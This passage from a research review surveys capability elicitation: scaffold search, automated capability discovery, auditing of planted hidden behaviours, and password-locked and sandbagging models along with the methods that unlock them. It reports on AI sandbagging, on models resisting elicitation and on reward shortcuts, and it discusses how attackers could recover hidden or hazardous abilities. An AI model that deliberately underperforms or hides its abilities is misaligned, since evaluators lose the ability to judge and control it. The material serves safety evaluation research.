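ARC Prize still regards the standard harness as the right basis for comparing companies, because every model faces the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant for assessing a hazard, since an attacker will use whatever works. It also fairly measures what Astra can do, because the adapter adds no knowledge of the games and only keeps what the model has already worked out. In the pipeline of Riegler and colleagues, by contrast, hand-made parts supplied most of the ability. TNW also reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. TNW does not describe what Nvidia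 built into the harness, so it is unclear how much of that result came from the model's own ability.

### Scaffolds written by models

In 2024, Hu, Lu and Clune proposed the automated design of agentic systems, in which one model, the meta-agent, programs new agents and builds on the designs it has already found. By early 2026, models had become good enough at programming to rewrite whole scaffolds. In Lee and colleagues' system, Meta-Harness, the designer is a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. It works in rounds:

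1. The agent looks through a folder that holds the code, the scores and the full run records of every scaffold tried so far.
2. It forms a view of what went wrong and writes one or more new scaffolds.
3. The system tests them on a set of tasks and adds the code, scores and records to the folder.

Access to the run records mattered most. On text classification (sorting texts under the right labels), the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the agent could read the full records, and 41.3% when it had only the code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores did not help. GEPA, the prompt optimizer, also uses such records, but a single evaluation here could produce up to 10 million tokens of them, far more than fits in a prompt. The agent searched the files as a programmer would, and in the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files per round.

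On TerminalBench-2, the search started from two strong scaffolds written by people. With Opus 4.6, the better of these scored 74.7%, and the machine-written scaffold scored 76.4%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%, the highest of any scaffold listed for that model. But Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They checked the code for answers to particular tasks, though the winning scaffold may still have scored highest partly by luck, and its 1.7-point lead with Opus 4.6 is only about one and a half tasks.

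Their maths experiment is better evidence. A search using one small open model produced a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems. This scaffold raised scores on 200 new olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Like GEPA's prompts, it also worked on models it had not been written for.

A typical search tested about 60 scaffolds and took a few hours. Lee and colleagues report the number of evaluations but not the dollar cost, which can be roughly estimated. Running 60 scaffolds once on each of 89 tasks takes 5,340 agent runs, which would cost $5,340 at $1 a run, or $53,400 at the $10 that AISI paid on average for its long cyber runs. By comparison, GEPA's prompt searches cost about $14 a task. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) also notes that a scaffold search gets far fewer steps than a prompt search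 because testing an agent is expensive. To use its steps more carefully, *HarnessFlow* (2026) keeps earlier designs in a tree and uses a fixed policy to divide the budget among the branches. Its scaffolds beat the plain starting point by 10.89 points on average and the strongest earlier method by 3.95.

A higher score can mean that the model succeeds more often on tasks it could already do, or that it can do tasks it never managed before. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the designer, then giving each system up to 128 attempts at every task. On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case, a new scaffold raised a 20-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 25 points, which put it 16 points above a 120-billion-parameter model in a basic scaffold. That lead was gone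 by the eleventh attempt. After 64 attempts, the small model had solved 56% of the cases in the new scaffold and 53% in the old one, while the large model had solved 60%. The new scaffold therefore mostly made the small model succeed more often on cases it could already solve. An attacker who can easily check answers could have got nearly all of that improvement by running the old scaffold repeatedly.

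On tasks where the agent has to find information, a better scaffold can go further and reveal an ability that no number of attempts with the basic one would have shown. One question in HotpotQA, the multi-document benchmark, asks about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The basic scaffold repeated the question as its second search query, and in 128 attempts it never retrieved the page on George Litto that held the answer. The new scaffold searched for his name, found the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

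Such cases were too rare to change the overall result for hard questions. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 70.7% of these questions at least once in its basic scaffold, and between 70.7% and 73.2% in the new scaffolds. A model four times the size solved 78.0% in the basic scaffold. A second search that included more hard questions made success more frequent, but no additional questions were solved.

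Machine-written scaffolds also tend to overfit the tasks used to develop them. *HarnessCompass* (2026) attributes this to letting the designer revise everything against one fixed set of tasks, which encourages shortcuts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the search produced a rule that allowed several labels per answer, since a legal case can involve several charges. The rule caused errors when they moved the scaffold to bank customers' questions, which each have exactly one right label. On three new datasets, the scaffold's score for tasks solved in 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the basic scaffold's. Lee and colleagues had found better transfer, with the highest average on nine new datasets, but they counted only single attempts. On that measure, Kim and colleagues also saw small gains on two of their three datasets.

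### Whether better models need scaffolds less

If a good scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its advantage should shrink as models improve. AISI looked for this on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, by comparing the strongest model in a very simple scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built at each date. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. AISI suggests that scaffolds may be losing their effect, that scores may be close to the benchmark's ceiling, or that scaffold builders may need time to catch up with new models, but its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

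A comparison on other tasks supports the idea that elaborate scaffolds now add little. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a human expert would need) that it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether two heavily engineered commercial scaffolds beat METR's general-purpose ones. Claude Code did better with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, and OpenAI's Codex did better with GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The commercial products are designed for a user who checks in from time to time, which may have held them back in a test without one.

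Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in data from a public leaderboard that runs 18 models in several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. After allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. The effects also depended on which model was paired with which scaffold, and on one benchmark the same switch raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Most of these comparisons use a single general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, so a weak baseline would exaggerate the gains from all the others. The data also cannot show a trend over time.

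These results are easier to reconcile by looking at what each scaffold provides. METR's simple and elaborate scaffolds all gave the model tools and a record of its earlier steps. The ARC-AGI-3 harness removed the model's reasoning, which lowered the score of the strongest model OpenAI had released by more than a third. Better models seem to need less code that plans for them, but they still need memory, tools and time.

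Newer models may gain more from extra time than their predecessors did. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models from several generations in the same simple scaffold, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's abilities more than an old one's. Though simple, the scaffold summarised earlier work when context space ran short and let the model submit up to 999 answers, in some runs with feedback on whether each was right.

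Models have also begun to build for themselves the tools that scaffold designers used to supply. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, then added programs to handle combat and predict the patrols. Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models might make advanced scaffolds unnecessary in this way, but they think it more likely that scaffolds will remain as important or become more so.

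If they are wrong, capabilities become even less obscure. Building an elaborate scaffold takes skill, and as long as the best results depend on one, people without that skill see less of what a model can do. AISI's specialists needed two weeks to gain their 10 points. If a plain loop with a large budget can do as well, anyone who can spend a few dollars per attempt can get the same result.

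## One model exploring what another can do

Prompt search and scaffold search both begin with a task that somebody has chosen. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes ACD, a system in which one language model, the *probing model*, invents tasks and a *target model* attempts them. Nobody tells the probing model which ability to look for, so ACD is a fairly direct test of whether software can find abilities that no person has listed.

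### How the search works

ACD uses *open-ended search*, in which a program has no fixed goal and keeps trying to produce things unlike those it has already produced. This requires a record of earlier results, so ACD keeps an archive of tasks. The archive starts with only trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly.

In each round, or generation, the probing model reads a few tasks from the archive and writes a new *task family* as a short Python program. The program contains two versions of the task, the instructions for the target model, and a function that scores each answer 1 or 0. Ordinary code can check tasks with a single right answer, but for others, such as writing a short story, the function uses a judge model, which in these experiments was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The probing model can revise its program up to five times. It sees how the target model did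 on each draft, so it can fix a faulty scoring function or make an easy task harder.

A novelty filter then compares the task with the archive. ACD converts the task's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the five archived tasks with the closest embeddings. GPT-4o compares the new task with these five, and ACD discards it unless GPT-4o rates it "interestingly new".

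The target model attempts each task five times, and ACD records a capability if the success rate reaches 60% and a failure otherwise. This rule suits a report on what a model does reliably, but it hides rare successes. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten would succeed in at least three of five attempts less than 1% of the time, so ACD would almost always record a failure.

### GPT-4o tests itself

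In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both the probing model and the target, and the search ran for 5,000 generations. ACD kept 1,330 tasks, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, legal drafting, recipes and debugging. The automatic scorers passed about 88% of GPT-4o's answers. They passed GPT-4o on every recipe and legal text task, but on only 55% of the advanced maths tasks.

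One of the successes was an origami task. GPT-4o had to work out what a square sheet would look like after four folds, each unfolded before the next. It correctly answered that the creases would form an asterisk and divide the sheet into eight triangles. One of the failures was on a much simpler task. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Both results come from a 2024 model and don't show what current models can do.

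The run cost $450 for 5,000 proposed tasks, or nine cents each, which Lu and colleagues round to ten cents per task created. Counting only the tasks ACD kept, the cost was about 34 cents each.

The researchers then paid crowd workers who had used language models 25 cents a task to check the results. The workers judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. To compare the automatic scoring with the workers' verdicts, the paper uses the *F1 score*, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the answers passed by the scorer that people also thought right. Recall is the share of the answers people thought right that the scorer passed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

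F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 1 if the scorer and the people always agree. ACD's score was 0.86, while an earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Benchmarking*, reported 0.9. Both figures offer limited reassurance, because F1 doesn't count wrong answers that the scorer correctly rejects. If three quarters of the answers were right, a scorer that approved every answer would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86.

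Testing another model on the same tasks requires no new search. When the researchers gave all 1,330 to Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, it did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks with several steps, though the gap was narrower in imaginative writing. It succeeded at almost none of the tasks that GPT-4o had failed. However, the search had adapted the tasks to GPT-4o, so it may have missed strengths peculiar to Llama.

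A new search with Llama3-8B as the target produced 1,395 tasks. Llama's success rate on the puzzles among them was only 28%, and on one puzzle it repeated the same deduction until it ran out of space. The training data of GPT-4o, the probing model, ended before this version of Llama came out, so it could not have included these failures, though researchers already knew that small models fail in such ways.

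### Why the new tasks kept coming

At the end of the 5,000 generations, the filter was still accepting about 20% of proposals, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. At that rate, the next new task would have cost about 45 cents. The cost per new task was rising slowly, and the search was far from exhausting the list.

GPT-4o may have far more abilities than 1,330 tasks can cover. But the filter was also lenient, and it kept two task families that were both about interpreting and generating origami instructions. Three shorter runs with different random starts covered roughly the same subjects, which suggests that the broad subjects appear early and many later finds are variations within them. The number of new tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the number of new abilities.

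A task can also be new to the archive without its result surprising anyone, such as GPT-4o writing a recipe. Lu and colleagues tried two ways of picking out the surprising results without reading everything themselves, and neither worked. Crowd workers called about 37% of the tasks surprising, which was too many to be useful. GPT-4o's predictions of what would surprise people included trivial successes and left out failures that the researchers found striking. They chose the examples by hand instead.

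*AutoDiscovery* (2025) had more success using surprise as a guide, though it searches datasets for unexpected patterns rather than models for abilities. It looks for results that surprise the language model running the search, and 67% of those also surprised experts in the field. If the same signal worked as well for abilities, people would have less to read, but an expert would still have to discard about a third of the finds.

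A developer who runs ACD thus gets a long list cheaply but can't treat it as complete. The search is useful to an attacker who would settle for any harmful ability, because it steadily supplies new tasks at 45 cents each. An attacker who wants a particular ability would do better to write the test himself.

### What the probing model can think of

ACD can find an ability only if the probing model thinks of a task that uses it, so the choice of probing model matters. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the probing model, with GPT-4o still the target and the novelty filter, the number of tasks kept rose from 1,330 to 2,873, in 46 groups. The total cost rose by about half, so the cost per kept task fell to roughly 23 cents.

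The target model had not changed, so the extra tasks came from differences in what Sonnet proposed. Many were unusual combinations, such as quantum-inspired music or languages for alien species. Lu and colleagues recommend using several probing models together, which would widen the search but still miss tasks that none of them would propose.

None of the 25 groups in GPT-4o's test of itself concerns weapons, hacking or any other recognised hazard. This is not evidence that GPT-4o was harmless, because it was told to look for surprising capabilities and failures, not dangerous ones. The model being tested also had no tools and only one text exchange per attempt, so the test could not reveal abilities that depend on a scaffold.

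*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) built on ACD but fixed the list of abilities before testing began. Its system, ACE, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to divide a subject into areas and then into named abilities. For mathematics, o4-mini listed 78 abilities and wrote 8,529 tasks to test them. To avoid testing every ability, ACE places them on a map, with related ones close together, and predicts the untested scores from the tested ones. It then tests the ability whose result should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

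ACE predicts scores by assuming that they change smoothly between similar abilities. That is reasonable for a general profile of a model, but it makes an obscure ability harder to find. If a model were good at one task and poor at everything similar, ACE would predict a low score for that task unless it happened to test it.

### Judging hard answers

The crowd workers thought far fewer of GPT-4o's answers were right on tasks they rated harder, but the automatic judge passed nearly the same share at every difficulty level. Agreement between the workers and the judge was lowest on tasks the workers rated "very difficult". Most likely, the judge passed many wrong answers to hard questions. The workers are also an imperfect standard, because they had at most two minutes per task and no special expertise.

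On a close reading, some of the successes that the researchers selected are wrong or unconvincing. In one, GPT-4o was asked to describe a solid from its front, side and top views, and it described a pyramid that is 3 units tall from base to apex but 5 units tall in total. Another was a logic puzzle about five houses, which the paper presents as a new variant with 17 clues. The version in the appendix has 15 and is the well-known zebra puzzle almost word for word, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. The judge also made the opposite mistake, marking GPT-4o's correct solution to a quadratic equation as a failure.

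Newer judges have the same weakness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found them right in 96% to 97% of cases overall, but in only 62% to 66% of ambiguous cases, depending on how much detail the prompt contained. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest using a panel of judges, which works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 55.8% of a specialised judge's wrong verdicts on a medical benchmark, about twice the baseline rate. A related judge had made 84 errors with high confidence, and the three models' median score was the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

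These errors matter most when the ability is rare. Suppose the model shows it in one of every 1,000 answers, and the judge passes 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge will pass about one real success and 50 failures. This still helps an expert, who has to read only about 51 answers instead of 1,000. But anyone who counted every pass as a success would put the model's success rate at about 5%, roughly 50 times the true rate.

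*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest such correction, if the judge passes a share o of all answers, a share t of the right ones and a share f of the wrong ones, the true success rate is (o − f)/(t − f). For a rare ability, this works only if the researcher knows f very precisely. In the example above, estimating f at 4.9% instead of 5% would more than double the result. The correction also doesn't show which passed answers are right.

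ACE had an easier job because maths problems have definite answers. The researchers checked 180 tasks by hand and found that o4-mini had correctly judged its own reference solutions in 165 of them. The model accepted only one of the eight wrong solutions but rejected 14 correct ones.

Checking was also cheap in ACD. At 25 cents per opinion, getting one crowd worker's opinion on each of the 1,330 kept tasks would cost about $330, less than the search itself. Expert checks at $50 per task would cost $66,500, nearly 150 times as much as the search.

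### From answers to agents

Later systems have mostly looked for failures, because developers want to fix them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) looks for recurring patterns of error, splitting a fixed budget between exploring new topics and searching near errors it has already found. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents. It takes 14 tasks from existing benchmarks and has a language model build variants, each with a working environment, a reference solution and a program that checks the result.

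They tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold in 347 such environments and collected 1,244 failures, which the system grouped and summarised in 536 descriptions. Some agents planned the necessary action but never carried it out. Others kept researching until the run ended, without creating the file they had to deliver.

Building a fair test was difficult. In 1,451 rounds, 349 candidates failed a basic check that the reference solution succeeds and that doing nothing fails. A reviewing model rejected another 638, so more than two thirds of the rounds produced nothing usable. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let a model earn the reward without doing the work. ACD left this kind of check to the probing model that had written the task. Shortcuts are especially misleading in a search for abilities because they make the target appear to have an ability it lacks.

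Faulty tasks can also make a target model look less capable than it is, since any model will fail an impossible task. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses an archive like ACD's and adds a filter to remove impossible tasks. But it also merges and alters the models during the search, so it creates abilities as well as finding them.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether their explanations of failures held up. For each explanation, the system built new tasks that kept the supposed cause but changed the setting. For 48 of the 119 explanations tested, the failure never recurred. Only 20 met the standard, which required the failure to recur in at least two thirds of three or more new tasks. ACD had no comparable step, and solving its two versions of a task is weak evidence that the target has a general ability.

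Agents also make each trial more expensive. Depending on the model and scaffold, a run used between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens on average. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the input alone would cost between 11 cents and $3.49. Each generation in ACD cost nine cents, which included writing a task, filtering it and testing it repeatedly.

With a fixed set of tasks, additional testing soon exposes fewer new failures. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) counted how many tasks for an airline assistant produced at least one failure. One conversation per task used 203,000 tokens and exposed failures in 32 tasks. The most thorough search listed used 1.2 million tokens and exposed failures in 42. Branching off from points within a conversation was more efficient than starting again each time, and exposed failures in 40 tasks with about half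 the tokens. ACD avoided such a plateau because it could always write another task, though the two origami families show that its new tasks were not always different from earlier ones.

### Investigators that look for a planted trait

Other researchers, including Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, have trained models to write prompts that bring out a behaviour named in advance. Their method searches for wording, as prompt optimization does, and reached an 85% rate of hallucination (confident false statements) in the target model.

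In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained hidden behaviours into 56 models and had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 try to identify each one. The agent knew only that there was something to find. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of target and tools. The most useful tools needed only the target's ordinary inputs and outputs. For example, the agent could have another model write varied prompts and then read all the answers together. Anyone who can use a model through a chat window could do much the same. Success varied with how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, so a good result on one type of target may not carry over to another.

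A planted behaviour lets researchers count what the search missed, which is impossible in ACD because nobody has a full list of GPT-4o's abilities. The count is reliable only if the model actually has the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an investigator that reported nothing unusual in one of the other six may have been right.

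## Abilities hidden on purpose in test models

When a search of an ordinary model fails to find an ability, researchers cannot tell whether the ability is absent or the search was too weak. They also know of only a few abilities that ordinary testing missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore deliberately hid abilities in models. They knew what each model could do, so they could measure how much of it each elicitation method recovered.

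### A lock made by training

A *password-locked model* gives good answers when the prompt contains a password and poor ones otherwise. To make one, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a capable model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, and a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong.

*Password-locked models*, an earlier post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying such models. Researchers can use them to test whether evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to see how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

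Greenblatt and colleagues call an ability hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester doesn't know that prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

They used four main tasks, with models of one to seven billion parameters:

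| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

### How few examples open the lock

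The researchers first tried *supervised fine-tuning*, which means training the model on demonstrations (problems with good answers), without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

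On code, maths and MMLU, the models became nearly as accurate without the password as with it. On code explanations they fell well short, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model they had learned to imitate, they caught up on code explanations too.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations were answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real ability. Adding more of these answers did not fix this. A tester who can supply only mediocre answers may therefore underestimate a model. The problem is worst for abilities that exceed what any human expert can demonstrate.

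Training a locked model on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked its abilities in the others. This happened between branches of maths, and between maths and code in a model with both locked. It also happened when each subject had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with. Someone could therefore recover a hazardous ability by training a model on examples of a harmless one, provided that both were locked.

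In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to sandbag, which means deliberately performing below their ability on a test, and a blue team had to identify them. Training on one correct answer from the affected test fully recovered the ability in every sandbagging model, but training on tests where the models were already doing their best was ineffective. A tester therefore needs some idea of what the model is hiding to choose a useful demonstration.

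The blue team classified only one of five models correctly when it relied on prompts and transcripts. The red team had given the harmless models distracting habits, which made them look suspicious. Fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model the blue team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

### Training without demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is possible even when nobody can write a good answer, as long as somebody can recognise one. In one version, called expert iteration, the locked model generated 640 answers in each of fifty rounds (32,000 in total), and the program trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden accuracy on code and on explaining mistakes, where the locked model sometimes gave a correct answer even without the password.

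Reinforcement learning worked less well on maths. Pythia-1B is so bad at it that a model imitating Pythia-1B produces almost no correct answers to learn from. If one answer in 100 is right, a round of 640 answers contains about six good examples, but if only one in 10,000 is right, about one round in sixteen contains any. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a locked model to produce random text when it wasn't given the password, reinforcement learning turned up no good answers to reward.

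Reinforcement learning often reached high accuracy in fewer steps when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few answers of middling quality.

*Exploration Hacking* (2026) addresses the broader concern that a model might itself resist elicitation. It reports that reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden ability of a strongly locked 14-billion-parameter model, but supervised fine-tuning succeeded.

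### A more resistant lock

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to stop people getting round their password locks with clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made a password lock harder to get round by adding *circuit-breaking*, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to be different when the password is missing.

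They and later researchers compared several ways of recovering the ability:

- few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question;
- prefilling, which supplies the opening words of the model's answer;
- activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network while it runs;
- noise injection, which makes small random changes to the weights in the hope of breaking the lock before the ability;
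- fine-tuning, either of all the weights or of a small added set (called LoRA).

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the original result. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden ability, but steering failed. On code, only fine-tuning worked.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these methods on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A "base" model has learned only to continue text, while an "instruct" model has also learned to follow instructions.

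| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning (all weights) | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the two ordinary password locks, five examples in the prompt worked far better than retraining the model. The task probably explains much of the apparent contradiction with Greenblatt and colleagues. The demonstrations were multiple-choice questions, and the 2024 experiments had needed a few hundred demonstrations for that kind of task. The results also varied a lot between runs. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model had a standard deviation of 17 points over five attempts.

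Circuit-breaking protected the instruct model best. Neither prompting method scored much above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and fine-tuning added only a few points. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which compares the network's internal activity in two conditions and trains only the parts that differ most, scored higher, at 39.2%. On the circuit-broken base model, however, plain prefilling beat every kind of retraining. No method came first on all four models, so a tester who tries only one method can easily conclude that a model lacks an ability it has.

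### Why steering had failed

Le and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at steering failed because of how they changed the network. They measured the model's internal state along a single direction, chosen to separate locked from unlocked behaviour. In one small Qwen model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As they raised the value, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then jumped. Steering that only raised the value to zero would not reach that point.

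Their method, *reference-grafting*, sets the value to what it would be in the unlocked model:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t·v

Here h is the internal state, v is the direction (of length 1) and t is the unlocked value. The formula replaces the state's component along v with t.

The tests covered eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Larger models were no harder to unlock, and at 32 billion parameters fine-tuning recovered the whole gap. On code, grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models that specialise in programming, but only 39% in a general one.

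These figures overstate how easily someone without the password could unlock the models, because Le and colleagues learned the unlocked value by running the password-locked models with the password. Niyigaba and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has the password does not need elicitation. When Le and colleagues estimated the value without the password, grafting recovered only about 28% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge.

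Grafting failed on circuit-broken models even with the password. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model, grafting did slightly worse than doing nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%. Multiple-choice scores for circuit-broken models, including those in the table above, may therefore overstate how much usable ability a method recovers.

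### What access to the weights is worth

A person with only a chat window can put solved examples in a prompt but cannot retrain the model. Prefilling requires an interface that lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Steering and noise injection require access to the model's weights.

Retraining is cheap for someone who can do it. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, a fine-tuning run on long-answer tasks took about an hour on one H100 processor, and a reinforcement learning run took about three. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, these runs cost about $3 and $9, less than the average of $14 per task for the prompt optimizer GEPA. The models were small, and larger ones would cost more to retrain. In the formula for discovery cost, a fine-tuning trial costs more than a prompt trial, but fine-tuning can greatly increase the chance of success if the searcher has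 good demonstrations.

Niyigaba and colleagues also compared the methods on larger models, which they had told to give wrong answers. These are the scores on MMLU, in per cent. Fine-tuning used LoRA and only four demonstrations:

| Model | No elicitation | Five solved examples | Prefilling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 42.3 | 60.1 |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 64.9 |
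| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 | 74.5 |

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, access to the weights gave a score 47 points higher than the better prompting method. The gain was nine points on GPT-OSS-20B, while on Qwen3-32B prompting scored 16 points higher. Someone who can only send prompts may therefore uncover all of one model's hidden abilities and almost none of another's, and cannot tell beforehand which result to expect.

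This experiment simulates an undiscovered ability less well than a password lock does, because the obstacle was an instruction that anyone who controls the whole prompt could delete. Llama's score without elicitation also reveals the hidden ability. Random guessing would score about 25%, so to score 16.5%, Llama must often have identified the right answer and avoided it.

Some companies give customers partial access to a model, letting them fine-tune it without giving them the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this is enough for simple reinforcement learning. The developer has full access from the start, so it can search for hidden abilities more easily than outsiders can. It loses that advantage if it publishes the weights, and benefits from it only if it does search.

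### Locks and accidents

In a post about the 2024 paper, Roger and Greenblatt caution that password-locked models do not represent accidentally hidden abilities very well. A locked model has seen many examples of excellent work on the exact task being tested, always with the password, so good answers are easy to bring out. An ability picked up from scattered text may take more demonstrations to bring out, or may never appear often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it.

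Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this worry with very small models that applied chains of simple functions to numbers. Some were trained with the lock from the start, and others had it added later. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still only a small amount. This suggests that fine-tuning also works on deeper locks, although a toy task cannot show how much deeper an accidental lock might be.

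Another of their tests was more like an ability being hidden by accident. Without using a password, they trained a model to do maths well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation. A few good examples in Spanish restored its performance. Real models have similar gaps. In 2022, for example, text-davinci-002 could do some arithmetic only when the prompt included the right sentence.

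How an ability was hidden also affects how to recover it. Le and colleagues found that one internal direction controlled a trained lock across subjects, so examples from school science unlocked knowledge of hazardous biology. But models told to answer wrongly used an almost unrelated direction, and grafting along it recovered nothing from a trained lock. An ability hidden by accident may not be controlled by any single direction.

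A locked model certainly had the ability before fine-tuning, but an ordinary model that improves after fine-tuning may have learned something new from the training. One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so a large gain from one is good evidence that the model already had the ability. A gain that takes several hundred demonstrations is harder to interpret.

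## How much ability novice users leave unused

Researchers or their programs ran all the searches described so far, but most people who use a model are not specialists and may be unable to use abilities that specialists have found. To measure this, researchers can give the same tasks to people without a model, people with one, and the model alone. *Uplift* is how much better people do with the model than without it. If the model alone does better than the people using it, they are leaving some of its ability unused.

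### Biology questions at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made this comparison on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English or film, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program in Python, and most of them did one long task, either with models or with only the internet. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours. People with models could use several together, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in mid-2025.

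The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the increase in accuracy, which went from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

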